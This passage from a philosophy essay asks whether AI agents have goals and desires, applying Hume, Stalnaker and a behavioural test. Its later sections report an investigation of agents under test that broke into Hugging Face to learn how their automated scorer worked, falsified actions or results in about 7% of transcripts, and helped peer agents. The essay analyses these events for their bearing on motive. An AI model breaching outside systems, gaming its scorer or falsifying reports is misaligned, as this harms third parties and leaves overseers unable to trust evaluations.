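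The party planner fits Hume's picture better than many people do. Its goal was written down before it made any plans, and an experimenter could delete the goal and see whether the invitations stopped. But somebody wrote that goal, as in belief-desire-intention software. Training supplied the language model's readiness to turn a stated goal into a plan. The agent doesn't need a further instruction to pursue its goals, and adding one would only restart Achilles's regress.

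We could also replace the goal with the sentence "You promised your neighbours a party, so you ought to hold one." A capable language model would presumably plan the party just as well. If so, an entry about what the agent ought to do could produce the plan without an entry about what it wants. On Stalnaker's theory, the agent would still desire the party, but only because the sentence had disposed it to hold one. Nagel took the same position about people.

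Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI systems, and note that some researchers write only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something. They object that the meaning of "as if" is unclear, and offer their behavioural test as a precise substitute. Arghal and colleagues report an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that behavioural tests have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents interact. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that we can infer less about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its internal model of the world differs from its real surroundings. These are reasons for caution about which goal an agent has, but they don't show that it has none. Someone who refuses to attribute a desire to the agent can still explain what it does by an end.

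### What the Hugging Face agents were after

A recent investigation explained the actions of AI agents by their apparent motive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test, as one might assume.

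Part of the evidence is that the agents could already produce the answers. If that had been their goal, they would have had no need to continue, so the case resembles the test in which Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes course. Many of the agents were also very confident that their tasks were impossible to solve properly. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got an answer and to disqualify them for using the wrong method. As METR understands it, the scorer made no such check. If so, the agents were mistaken, but that doesn't undermine the explanation, just as it doesn't matter that the meeting wasn't over when Erin left the room.

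METR based these findings on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the record was missing. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small tests. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that motivates it, just as the vain man at the newsstand was wrong about why he went there. But we don't have to trust that reasoning to know that the agents carried on when they already had the answers.

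Learning about the scorer was a means to getting a passing score. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to help the others. Some of them had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". So each agent may have had ends other than its own passing score.

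METR explains what the agents did by their ends and their beliefs about how to achieve them. This explanation is informative, but it leaves open whether the agents had desires. A Humean can add that they desired to pass, but would again need separate evidence of that desire, such as the agents losing interest in the scorer if they learned that their scores no longer counted. METR couldn't have tested this on the main model involved because it had no way to run the model.
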